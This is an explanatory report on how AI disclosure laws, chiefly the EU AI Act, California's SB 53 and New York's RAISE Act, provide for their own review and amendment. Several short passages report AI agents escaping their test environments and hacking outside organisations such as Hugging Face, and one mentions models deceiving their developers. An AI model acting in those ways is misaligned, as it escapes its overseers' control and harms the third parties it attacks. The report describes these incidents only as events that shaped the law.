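# How AI Disclosure Laws Provide for Their Own Revision

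## What does it mean for an AI disclosure law to plan its own revision?

An AI disclosure law requires developers of AI systems to publish or report information about the risks of those systems, but does not limit how much risk they may take. Since 2024, the European Union and several US states have passed laws that rely wholly or partly on disclosure. The legislators did not know which stricter or looser rules would make sense later, so they included provisions for changing the laws. These provisions require agencies to reassess a law by a set date or report to the legislature, and some let an agency change part of the law. A disclosure law plans its own revision when its text specifies who must review it, when they must do so, and who may then change it.

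The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of the three laws that matter most here. It regulates AI across the European Union and goes well beyond disclosure, banning some uses and setting detailed requirements for others. Its disclosure duties fall mainly on developers of general-purpose models, who must give information about training data and, for the most powerful models, about risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". The largest developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

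New York's counterpart is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes nearly the same duties. It also authorizes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write further rules. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

As a rule, only a legislature can amend a statute, which is a law it has passed. An agency rule is also binding, but the agency that issues it under a statute's authority can amend it without going back to the legislature. This difference largely decides how fast a number in a law can change. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust, by rule, the definitions that determine which companies the law covers. *California's SB 53*, by the think tank FPF, explains that under the final version a state department may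 recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

The number is usually a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or developer. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth of that amount. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach 10^26, and under 12 days to reach 10^25.

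### Why legislators asked for information first

California's disclosure law, SB 53, grew out of a failed attempt at something stronger. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to undergo annual independent audits, with penalties tied to the cost of a model's computation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly committee analysis, he faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and insisted that any framework must keep pace with the technology. He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published in June 2025. It endorses no particular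 bill, but SB 53's findings cite it and closely repeat several of its principles.

The report starts from an "evidence dilemma", a phrase taken from an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. By 2025 there was solid evidence that AI contributed to scams, fabricated intimate images and biased decisions. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but partial, and experts disagreed about whether society-wide harm was months or decades away.

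Legislators could not have settled this by studying it longer, because the companies held much of the relevant information. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The developers averaged 31% for disclosing what they do to reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. The report compares this to the energy industry, whose companies did not fully share their insights into climate change with policymakers, without attributing the same motives to AI companies. It recommends "evidence-generating policy": required publication, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting. These measures are appealing partly because they add little cost. Developers already produce much of this information for their own use, and they only have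 to file incident reports when incidents occur.

Critics of this approach worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents, governments receive them, and nothing else happens. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency alone neither repairs nor prevents harm. They reply that public information lets journalists, researchers and agencies put pressure on companies, and that companies may compete on safety once outsiders can compare them. They add that a concrete plan for analysing disclosures and basing later decisions on them can turn publication into progress. Disclosure may improve companies' behaviour directly, but if a disclosure law exists mainly to inform the state, it loses much of its justification without a plan for using the reports.

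Politics also pushed towards disclosure. A later California Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the first draft of the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and secured amendments that brought it closer to California's law. So disclosure was both what the experts recommended and roughly what the governors would sign. The difference between these reasons could matter when revision is due, because people who supported disclosure as the most regulation they could accept have less reason to use the reports than people who supported it as a way to learn.

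The California Report is most specific about revision when it discusses thresholds. Training compute has advantages as a measure because developers can estimate it before training and there are fairly authoritative methods for counting it. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, developers have shifted some computation from training a model to running it, and compute is a poor guide to how many people will use a model or for what. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should serve at most as a first filter. They want lawmakers to be able to change the number or replace the measure altogether.

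One proposal is to judge any threshold by how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check the result. Under SB 53, the department that reviews the law's definitions each year considers close versions of all three tests. The related proposal for incident reporting is to start with a tightly defined set of harms, study the reports that come in, and then revise the reporting criteria. This works only if someone does that analysis and someone else can act on it.

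### The feedback loop, link by link

The path from a developer's report to a decision about the rule is the feedback loop. It has six links:

1. A developer reports.
2. An agency collects the reports.
3. Someone analyses them.
4. Someone recommends what to do.
5. A body with the power to act decides.
6. The rule changes, or that body deliberately keeps it.

Reporting fails when an incident happens and the state doesn't learn of it through the channel it created for reports. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A serious hack can fall outside the law's definition because, apart from certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer,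 an event must involve death, injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law sets the threshold for that risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

A developer may also leave out information that the law does cover. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. If companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may decide that it does not, and outsiders cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy as a warning about this problem.

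Collection can fail even when developers file everything. Reports may go to several offices in incompatible forms, or so many trivial ones may arrive that staff miss the serious ones. The California Report cites this second danger as its reason for starting with a narrow definition. A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable but misses events like the Hugging Face hack, and that is tolerable only if someone later widens the definition.

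Analysis takes money and expertise. The US cybersecurity agency CISA faces an estimated cost of billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory cyber incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues use this figure to show what an adequate system may require, though they expect the benefits to exceed the cost. When analysis fails, the annual report typically counts incidents without explaining them. Outside researchers may be unable to explain them either, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

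A recommendation can be missing, or it can address the wrong subject because the people writing it have too narrow a remit. In California, the yearly recommendations that SB 53 requires cover only three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". They don't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the law requires nobody to recommend closing the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed, although an agency or a legislator could still propose it. New York's office may recommend updates to any part of its act.

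Even a good recommendation achieves little if the body with the power to adopt it never takes it up. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's case against copying the law at federal level, lists this among its objections. An agency's annual report to the legislature is useful in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, but it would be a weaker safeguard in a legislature that acts less often.

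The last link can fail obviously, when lawmakers agree on a change that takes effect too late to matter. It can also fail in a way that is hard to see. If the 10^26 threshold still stands in 2030, lawmakers may have studied the reports and found the number still right, or nobody may have read them. The text of the law would be the same either way, so a deliberate decision to keep a rule has to leave some other trace, such as a vote, published reasons or a reply to the agency's recommendation. Changes to a rule are easier to trace. For example, California has amended its data breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information, in response to evidence of new threats.

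### When a loop counts as working

A feedback loop works if different reports would have led to a different decision, whichever direction the decision goes. Legislators might tighten a reporting duty after a run of near misses, or raise a compute threshold because years of reports on smaller frontier models showed nothing worrying. They might also keep a rule because the reports supported it, which counts as learning if contrary reports would have led them to change it. A legislature that tightens a law for reasons unrelated to the reports has not used the loop, even if the stricter law is a good one.

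Nobody can rerun a legislative session with different evidence, so in practice the test relies on indirect signs: whether the decision cites the reports, whether it follows or responds to a recommendation, and whether its timing and content fit what the reports contained. Passing the test does not show that the new rule is good, since lawmakers can respond faithfully to evidence and still write a poor rule. Whether the rule reduces harm is a separate and harder question.

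Events in California in late 2026 show why the route matters. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. On 18 November the state released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments.

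Evidence clearly influenced people here, but most of it does not seem to have come through SB 53. The Governor convened the expert group by executive order, and the Hugging Face hack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Some developer filings may still have played a part, because the agency that wrote the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The recommendations are not yet law. The first agency reports that SB 53 itself requires are due on 1 January 2027.

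## What tools can a statute use to bring about its own revision?

Legislators commonly use five tools to build revision into a statute. One is to require agency reports, as SB 53 does. The tools differ in who must act, how fast they can work, what evidence they draw on, and what happens to the rule if nobody acts.

| Tool | Who must act | Default outcome | Speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
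| Review clause | A named body studies the law, then the legislature decides | The law stays as it is | The review interval plus the time to pass a statute | Whatever the reviewer gathers, often on the whole law |
| Mandated report with recommendations | An agency reports, then the legislature decides | The law stays as it is | Often yearly, plus the time to pass a statute | The subjects that the statute lists |
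| Delegated power | An agency, sometimes subject to a legislative veto | The existing rule stays | Months to a few years | The agency's data, expert advice and public comments |
| Automatic adjustment | Nobody, apart from the official who does the sum | The rule changes by formula | Immediate, on set dates | A single index or statistic |
| Sunset clause | The legislature, if it wants to keep the law | The law or power ends | A fixed date, often years away | None, unless the statute also requires an evaluation |

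A review clause requires a named body to study how the law has worked, but not that anyone act on the findings. Amendment can also be slow. The EU took more than three years to adopt the AI Act after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. It helps if the reviewer can propose legislation itself. The Commission often reviews EU laws and is normally the only body that can propose new ones, whereas a US state agency usually has to persuade a legislator to introduce a bill.

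The wording of the deadline also matters. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University, who studied periodic review for a federal advisory body, count at least 20 US statutes that call for reviews at fixed intervals and at least 20 that call for them "periodically" or "from time to time" (*Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2021). Their interviews with agency staff suggested that agencies are more likely to carry out a review when a statute specifically requires it and gives a clear interval. The statutes typically don't explain the intervals they set. Bennear and Wiener think reviews should be more frequent where conditions change fast and there is more to learn, and less frequent where each review costs the agency and society a lot. By that reasoning, AI laws need short intervals, provided the agency has enough staff to learn something in that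 time.

A mandated report does not change what happens if the legislature does nothing, but its recommendations can give legislators something close to a draft amendment. Its weakness is its limited scope, since the agency need only cover the subjects listed in the statute, which in California are three definitions. Yearly reports partly make up for this, because a legislature that ignores one will receive another, perhaps just after an incident has made the subject urgent.

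Delegated power lets the agency change the rule itself. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds by delegated act, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Delegation is usually faster than legislation but can still be slow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that US rulemaking is too slow to keep up with improvements in algorithms. A federal agency must normally publish a proposal and consider public comments, and a White House office reviews significant rules.

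With an automatic adjustment, the statute sets a formula and an official applies it, so the law changes by default. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, included an adjustment for inflation, as Arnold and Bernardo note in *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), a submission to the experts drafting the California Report. Such a formula responds only to its index. Suppose a law covers models costing more than $100 million to train, and prices rise by 3% a year. After five years the threshold is about $116 million. If better algorithms have meanwhile made it cheaper to reach a given capability, the threshold has moved in the wrong direction. An index of algorithmic progress would avoid this, but only if people could agree on how to measure that progress.

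A sunset clause reverses the usual default, because the law expires unless the legislature acts to keep it. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) reports that Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University recommended such clauses at a 2016 conference to stop outdated rules from becoming permanent. The clause sets a date for a decision but produces no evidence to inform it. It also favours expiry, because the law ends if a divided legislature cannot agree, even if the reports supported keeping it.

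Legislators and agencies can combine these tools. In January 2021 the US health department combined a duty to review with a sunset, finalising a rule under which its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on time. According to a comment by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the department later argued that it was unreasonable to expect it to carry out the reviews, which it said would cost too much and divert staff from other priorities. It withdrew the rule in 2022. The threat of expiry can make an agency pay attention to reviews, but if the agency lacks the staff to do them, good regulations might expire along with bad ones.

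### Planned adaptive regulation

One reason to plan revision in advance is that a regulator cannot know everything it needs to know when it writes a rule. *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, by the economist Lynne Kiesling and the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee in Notice & Comment, makes this point, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of the knowledge is scattered among many people, and the regulator can collect some of it by asking, as disclosure rules do. But some of it does not exist yet, such as how companies will respond and which technologies will appear, so someone has to be ready to reopen the decision once that knowledge arrives.

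Scholars of risk regulation call a rule designed this way "planned adaptation" or "planned adaptive regulation". *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reserves the term for programmes with both a prior commitment to re-evaluate the policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

They then looked for US federal programmes that met both conditions. They had reason to expect many, because every president from Carter to Clinton had ordered or endorsed some review of existing rules. A published summary of a government-wide review in 1992 yielded eleven candidates, enquiries among lawyers and officials yielded twelve more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32. The researchers excluded more than half, either because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or because it did not involve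 substantive changes to rules. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers found no sign that any agency had kept them.

Other candidates met only one of the conditions. In some, an agency altered or dropped rules without trying to find out what they had achieved, which McCray and colleagues call "changing without learning". Others showed "learning without changing". For instance, the federal highway safety agency did a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

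Five of the 32 programmes remained, covering air pollution standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The researchers had looked for promising cases, so the share among all American regulatory programmes is probably much lower, although they allow that further searching might find more such programmes. They describe the drug programme as a weak form of planned adaptation.

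In these terms, each tool has a typical weakness. A mandated report can easily produce learning but no change in the law. An inflation adjustment changes the law without any learning, as does a sunset clause if the law expires before anyone has studied it. A disclosure law with no provision for revision gathers facts but doesn't commit anyone to reconsider the law.

The air pollution programme avoids these weaknesses by combining tools. Congress requires a scientific review of each standard every five years and lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) change the standard. EPA staff summarise the research, a committee of outside scientists checks the summary, and the head of the agency decides. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. Still, some standards have become stricter and others looser. The agency has also changed what it measures.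 Its standard for airborne particles once covered all sizes, but later versions focused on smaller particles after studies linked these most strongly to illness. The California Report argues for the same freedom for compute thresholds.

All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. Air accident investigators, for example, work independently of the agency that certifies aircraft. Wiener and Bennear (2019) write in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that the agency that issued a rule usually has the best data and the legal authority to change it, but may be reluctant to spend staff time criticising its own work. Delegated power gives the decision to such an agency. The air programme suggests a remedy in which the agency decides but outsiders check the evidence.

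The push for planned adaptation has also tended to come from outside the agencies. Congress imposed the air quality reviews, and McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted correcting its own rules. They add that researchers and their funders have little reason to study a decision that everyone treats as permanent, whereas a known review date creates demand for evidence. A statute that schedules its own review may therefore improve the evidence and make it more likely that someone uses it.

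### Less certainty for the regulated

The main drawback these scholars weigh against learning is uncertainty for those who must comply. A company may lose the money it spent complying with a rule when that rule changes, and it may seem unfair to enforce a rule that the agency could soon soften. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) adds that the rule of law depends partly on people being able to plan, and cites the law professor Aaron Nielson's argument that some rigidity in regulation is good. At the 2016 conference, Kenneth Oye, one of the planned adaptation researchers, said that established firms tend to prefer the rules they have already done well under. These firms also worry that revision will only make rules stricter. Regulators have reasons for caution too, because a change can look arbitrary or cast doubt on the case for the original rule.

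The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), which organised the conference, replies that some instability is unavoidable because the technology is changing anyway. A rule that nobody revises gradually becomes outdated, and then either a crisis forces an abrupt overhaul or the rule stays in force. Morgan gave the example of cast parts, in which regulators required extra metal when casting was poorly understood. The requirement is still there, although engineers now understand casting well.

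This reply is convincing about timing, since companies can plan around a scheduled review more easily than around a scandal. But companies cannot tell from a schedule what the review will decide. Arnold and Bernardo therefore propose limiting the range of permitted changes as well as fixing the timetable and procedure.

Revising a disclosure law probably places only a modest burden on developers as long as the changes affect only disclosure. A developer that must report a wider set of incidents has to change its procedures but not redesign its models. Developers have much more at stake if revision could turn a reporting duty into a limit on what they may build or release.

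### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows why delegated power is attractive. Suppose that each of the six links in the feedback loop holds with probability 0.8. Suppose also that the links hold or fail independently of one another. The probability that the whole loop closes is then

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

So a loop made of fairly reliable parts fails about three times out of four. If the agency has the power to change the rule, it can act on its own analysis and need not send a recommendation to anyone else. That removes one link:

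0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

The improvement depends on the agency being as willing to decide as the legislature was. If lawsuits or lobbying make the agency so cautious that its probability of deciding falls from 80% to 64%, the probability of completing the loop falls back to 26%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption because the links share causes. An agency that is short of money will probably be bad at collecting reports, analysing them and making recommendations, while a serious incident may make everyone more diligent at once. Suppose that conditions are good in half of all cases, with each link holding with probability 0.95, and bad in the other half, with a probability of 0.65. The average for each link is still 0.8, but the six-link loop now closes about 41% of the time. Removing a link through delegation would raise this only to 44%, whereas improving the bad conditions from 0.65 to 0.8, perhaps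 by funding the agency properly, would raise it to 50%.

Links can also work against each other, as when fuller reporting swamps the analysts. None of these probabilities comes from data.

### Legal limits on delegated power

In the US, the non-delegation doctrine limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to an agency. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2024) explains that a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have applied this requirement leniently, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lack of such a principle since 1935. The paper reported that some commentators expected the Court to become stricter, but in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court applied the usual test and upheld a programme that funds telecommunications services. A delegation is still legally safer if the statute gives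 the agency specific guidance.

The way courts read statutes is a more practical obstacle. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists the end of "Chevron deference" among the developments that affect how quickly agencies can update definitions. Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency therefore cannot rely on reinterpreting an old definition to cover new models, and a legislature that wants the definition to change should say so expressly.

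Federal agencies must also avoid "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, whether they are loosening a rule or tightening it. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the highway safety agency's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately justified the repeal. The need to justify changes slows agencies down, but it also makes them publish their reasons, so outsiders can check whether reported evidence influenced the decision.

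The federal non-delegation doctrine does not bind state legislatures, whose powers depend on their state constitutions. California's courts allow delegation if the legislature settles the fundamental policy and gives adequate direction for carrying it out. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court accepted a proposed ordinance that tied firefighters' pay in Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles, so that it would adjust automatically. Delegating the power to update a compute threshold would probably be lawful under this test. If so, giving a California department only the right to recommend new definitions was a political choice.

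New York's courts look closely at whether an agency has made policy that belongs to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down an agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. The office that will write rules under the RAISE Act has express authority to do so, which strengthens its position, but it could face a similar challenge if it tried to bring back strict duties that lawmakers had considered and dropped.

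Arnold and Bernardo suggest using a purpose clause to address both legal and political problems with delegation. Legislators often fear that an agency will extend a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots. The clause can rule this out by limiting future updates to, for instance, models that are the most advanced in some domain or that substantially increase a named risk. It can also direct the agency to remove models from coverage when it confidently believes they pose little danger. The clause would give courts a principle to apply and companies some idea of how much the rule could change. The agency would still need the expertise and staff to make the updates.

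Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), an EU law may let the Commission supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements". The EU's Court of Justice treats a provision as essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. It may also allow Parliament or the Council to revoke the power or to block an individual delegated act.

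The AI Act relies on this division. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes the Act as difficult to amend but notes its mechanisms for amending certain key provisions. A compute threshold fits this arrangement fairly well. Parliament and the Council have already decided that models with systemic risk should carry extra duties, and the threshold helps identify those models. Forbidding the release of such models until they pass an independent test would be a new political choice, and the Commission would almost certainly need a new law to do it.

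## How does the EU AI Act provide for its own revision, and what did the first review find?

The EU AI Act combines two of these tools, review clauses and delegated power. The review clauses are in Article 112. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must carry out these reviews:

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Each year from 2025 | Banned practices and high-risk uses | Yearly |
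| 2 August 2028 | The areas in which a use can count as high-risk, the list of systems with extra transparency duties, and the system of supervision | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | The powers and resources of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models | Once |
| 2 August 2028 | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Every four years |
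| 2 August 2028 | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | Every three years |
| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency | Every four years |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement | Once |

The yearly review covers two lists. Article 5 lists banned practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and Annex III lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

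Neither list includes the duties of developers of general-purpose models, the part of the Act that most resembles a disclosure law. No clause requires a separate review of those duties, so the Commission need not assess them until it evaluates the whole Act in 2029, four years after they took effect. Article 112 does require the Commission to propose amendments earlier "if necessary", but the Commission decides whether they are necessary.

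Article 112 also leaves the choice of evidence fairly open. The 2028 report on supervision must cover the budgets and staff of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the available technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. In every review, the Commission must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". The article does not specifically require the Commission to use the incident reports that developers file under the Act.

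### What the Commission can change on its own

Banning another practice requires a new EU law, which the Commission proposes and Parliament and the Council must both accept, because Article 290 TFEU reserves that kind of political choice for the legislature. Parliament and the Council have already set the requirements for high-risk systems, so Article 7 lets the Commission add, reword or remove high-risk uses in Annex III by delegated act.

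The Commission can add a use to the list only if the use belongs to one of eight areas, which include education, employment, policing and border control, and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission considers factors such as the purpose of the system, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do. Article 7 mentions reports to national authorities as one kind of evidence of harm, so incident reports could matter here even though Article 112 doesn't mention them.

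The second test is comparative, and the Act sets no absolute level of risk that a use must reach. In its first review, the Commission applied the test to AI cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowd density. Although these cameras fall within the area of law enforcement, the Commission decided that they posed less risk than the policing uses on the list, mainly because a traffic offence has milder consequences than a criminal one.

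The first test can exclude a use no matter how risky it is. One member state asked whether chatbots that offer emotional support should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that most do not fit any listed use, though some do, such as chatbots that recognise emotions. Only the legislature can add a use that lies outside all eight areas, and the Commission does not have to consider new areas until 2028.

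The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, if doing so would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. That condition may be hard to meet, because dropping a requirement usually reduces protection unless another law now covers the same risk.

The three main parts of the Act are open to revision in different ways. The Commission must review both the bans and the high-risk uses every year, but it can change only the high-risk uses. For general-purpose models, it can change what developers must document and the compute threshold, but it does not have to review either every year.

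Under Article 97, the Commission's delegated power initially lasts five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before that period ends, or by about November 2028. The power then continues for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. It therefore renews by default, whereas under an ordinary sunset clause it would expire. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time.

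Article 112 requires the yearly review only until the delegation ends. If Parliament ended the delegation in 2029, the Commission would no longer have to review the bans each year, even though the delegation never gave it power over them.

Parliament and the Council can also each veto a delegated act, but they cannot amend it. They have three months to object after the Commission adopts the act, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner only if both tell the Commission early that they will not object. This period is in addition to the time needed to prepare the act.

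### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, contains much of the detail about what developers of general-purpose models should do. A developer can follow the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The Code can be changed without amending the Act, so in principle it is the easiest part of the system to keep up to date.

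Article 56 of the AI Act requires the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether codes of practice are achieving their objectives. The AI Office must also encourage review and adaptation of the codes "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge. Neither provision sets an interval, which is a weakness if Bennear and Wiener's findings about US agencies also hold for the EU.

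In July 2026, as part of a wider package, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 56. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, but it can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act. The stated reason is that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. A revised code can now come into use with less procedure, but the Commission has lost one way of turning a voluntary code into a rule for everyone. It can still set common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

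### The first yearly review

The first yearly review was due in August 2025. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed the deadline and planned to finish in April. The Commission published the review on 20 May 2026, about nine months late.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on the views of member states, a public consultation, and a database of incidents. It warns that there was little experience to learn from. The bans had applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them would not apply until August 2026. The high-risk requirements were not in force, and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

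Member states gave their views at meetings in May and June 2025. Most of those present saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many said the same about the high-risk list, and seven confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that it was too early to tell.

The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 93 from business and other associations, and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list. The European Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the current lists. This reading is generous because the consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules, and many respondents may have had no view on the lists.

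The third source was the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Its software gathers reports of AI incidents from public sources, mostly the news media. The Commission took all 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025 and sorted them as follows:

- Almost half were outside the Act or already covered by other EU law. They included copyright disputes, breaches of privacy and military uses of AI.
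- About 10% involved regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which the Act treats as a separate class of high-risk system.
- Some involved deepfakes without labels, which the Act's transparency rules would cover once they applied.
- Others described risks that had not yet harmed anyone.
- Around 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, seemed relevant to the bans or the high-risk list.

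The Commission studied only the last group in detail. It compared about two thirds of these incidents with the list of bans and the rest with the high-risk list. All its proportions are rough because the database contains only short summaries, many of which lack the facts needed to classify an incident.

Press reports are a biased sample of AI harms, though they are a reasonable place to start when no better data exist. Journalists are likely to hear about a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl, because the victim knows about it and can complain, but a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved. The review could therefore detect visible harms much better than hidden ones, and many high-risk uses cause hidden harm.

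### One gap and a long list to monitor

In reviewing the bans, the Commission looked for harmful practices that neither Article 5 nor other EU laws dealt with. It identified only one potential gap, the use of AI systems to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act already banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The Commission concluded that these bans did not apply, because systems that generate such material depict their victims without manipulating them into harmful behaviour.

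The Commission marked many other subjects for monitoring. Scams were common among the incidents. The existing bans may cover some of them if the financial harm is significant enough, and the Commission wanted to see how member states would interpret that condition. A significant number of incidents involved political disinformation, which falls within the high-risk area of justice and democratic processes but doesn't clearly match any use listed there. Respondents to the consultation also raised AI companions, addictive design, debt collection, tenant screening, and emotion recognition in migration control.

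One item on this list, a member state's suggestion to ban AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, looks more important now than it did in 2025. The Commission thought that existing cybersecurity and criminal laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, but marked the subject for further monitoring. The ban would probably not have applied to the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations in 2026, since they were not built to spread malware, but the suggestion shows that at least one government was already worried about AI-enabled hacking.

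Marking a subject for monitoring commits the Commission to very little, because it did not specify how much harm, or what kind of evidence, would lead it to propose a change. For several subjects, the Commission said it was waiting because it lacked evidence, which is fair when the rules have barely begun to apply. But it could give the same reason next year if nobody collects better data before then. The Commission says it will coordinate monitoring with national authorities before the next assessment.

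The first review used no evidence from the Act's own incident reports. Companies that sell high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, but that duty had not yet taken effect. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025, but the Commission's sample of incidents ended two months before that duty began. The review also appeared so late that its incident data were almost a year old.

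The Commission completed the later steps of the feedback loop by analysing evidence and identifying a gap, but the evidence did not come from developers' reports, which are the first step. The review therefore does not show whether disclosure under the Act leads to better rules. At most, it shows that a review clause can make an agency gather evidence from other sources, though the Commission did so late.

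### The Digital Omnibus

The EU was already amending the Act while the Commission was finishing its review. On 19 November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes meant to make the Act simpler to apply. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, thirteen days before the Commission published its review. Both institutions formally adopted the text in June, and it took effect on 27 July as Regulation 2026/1744.

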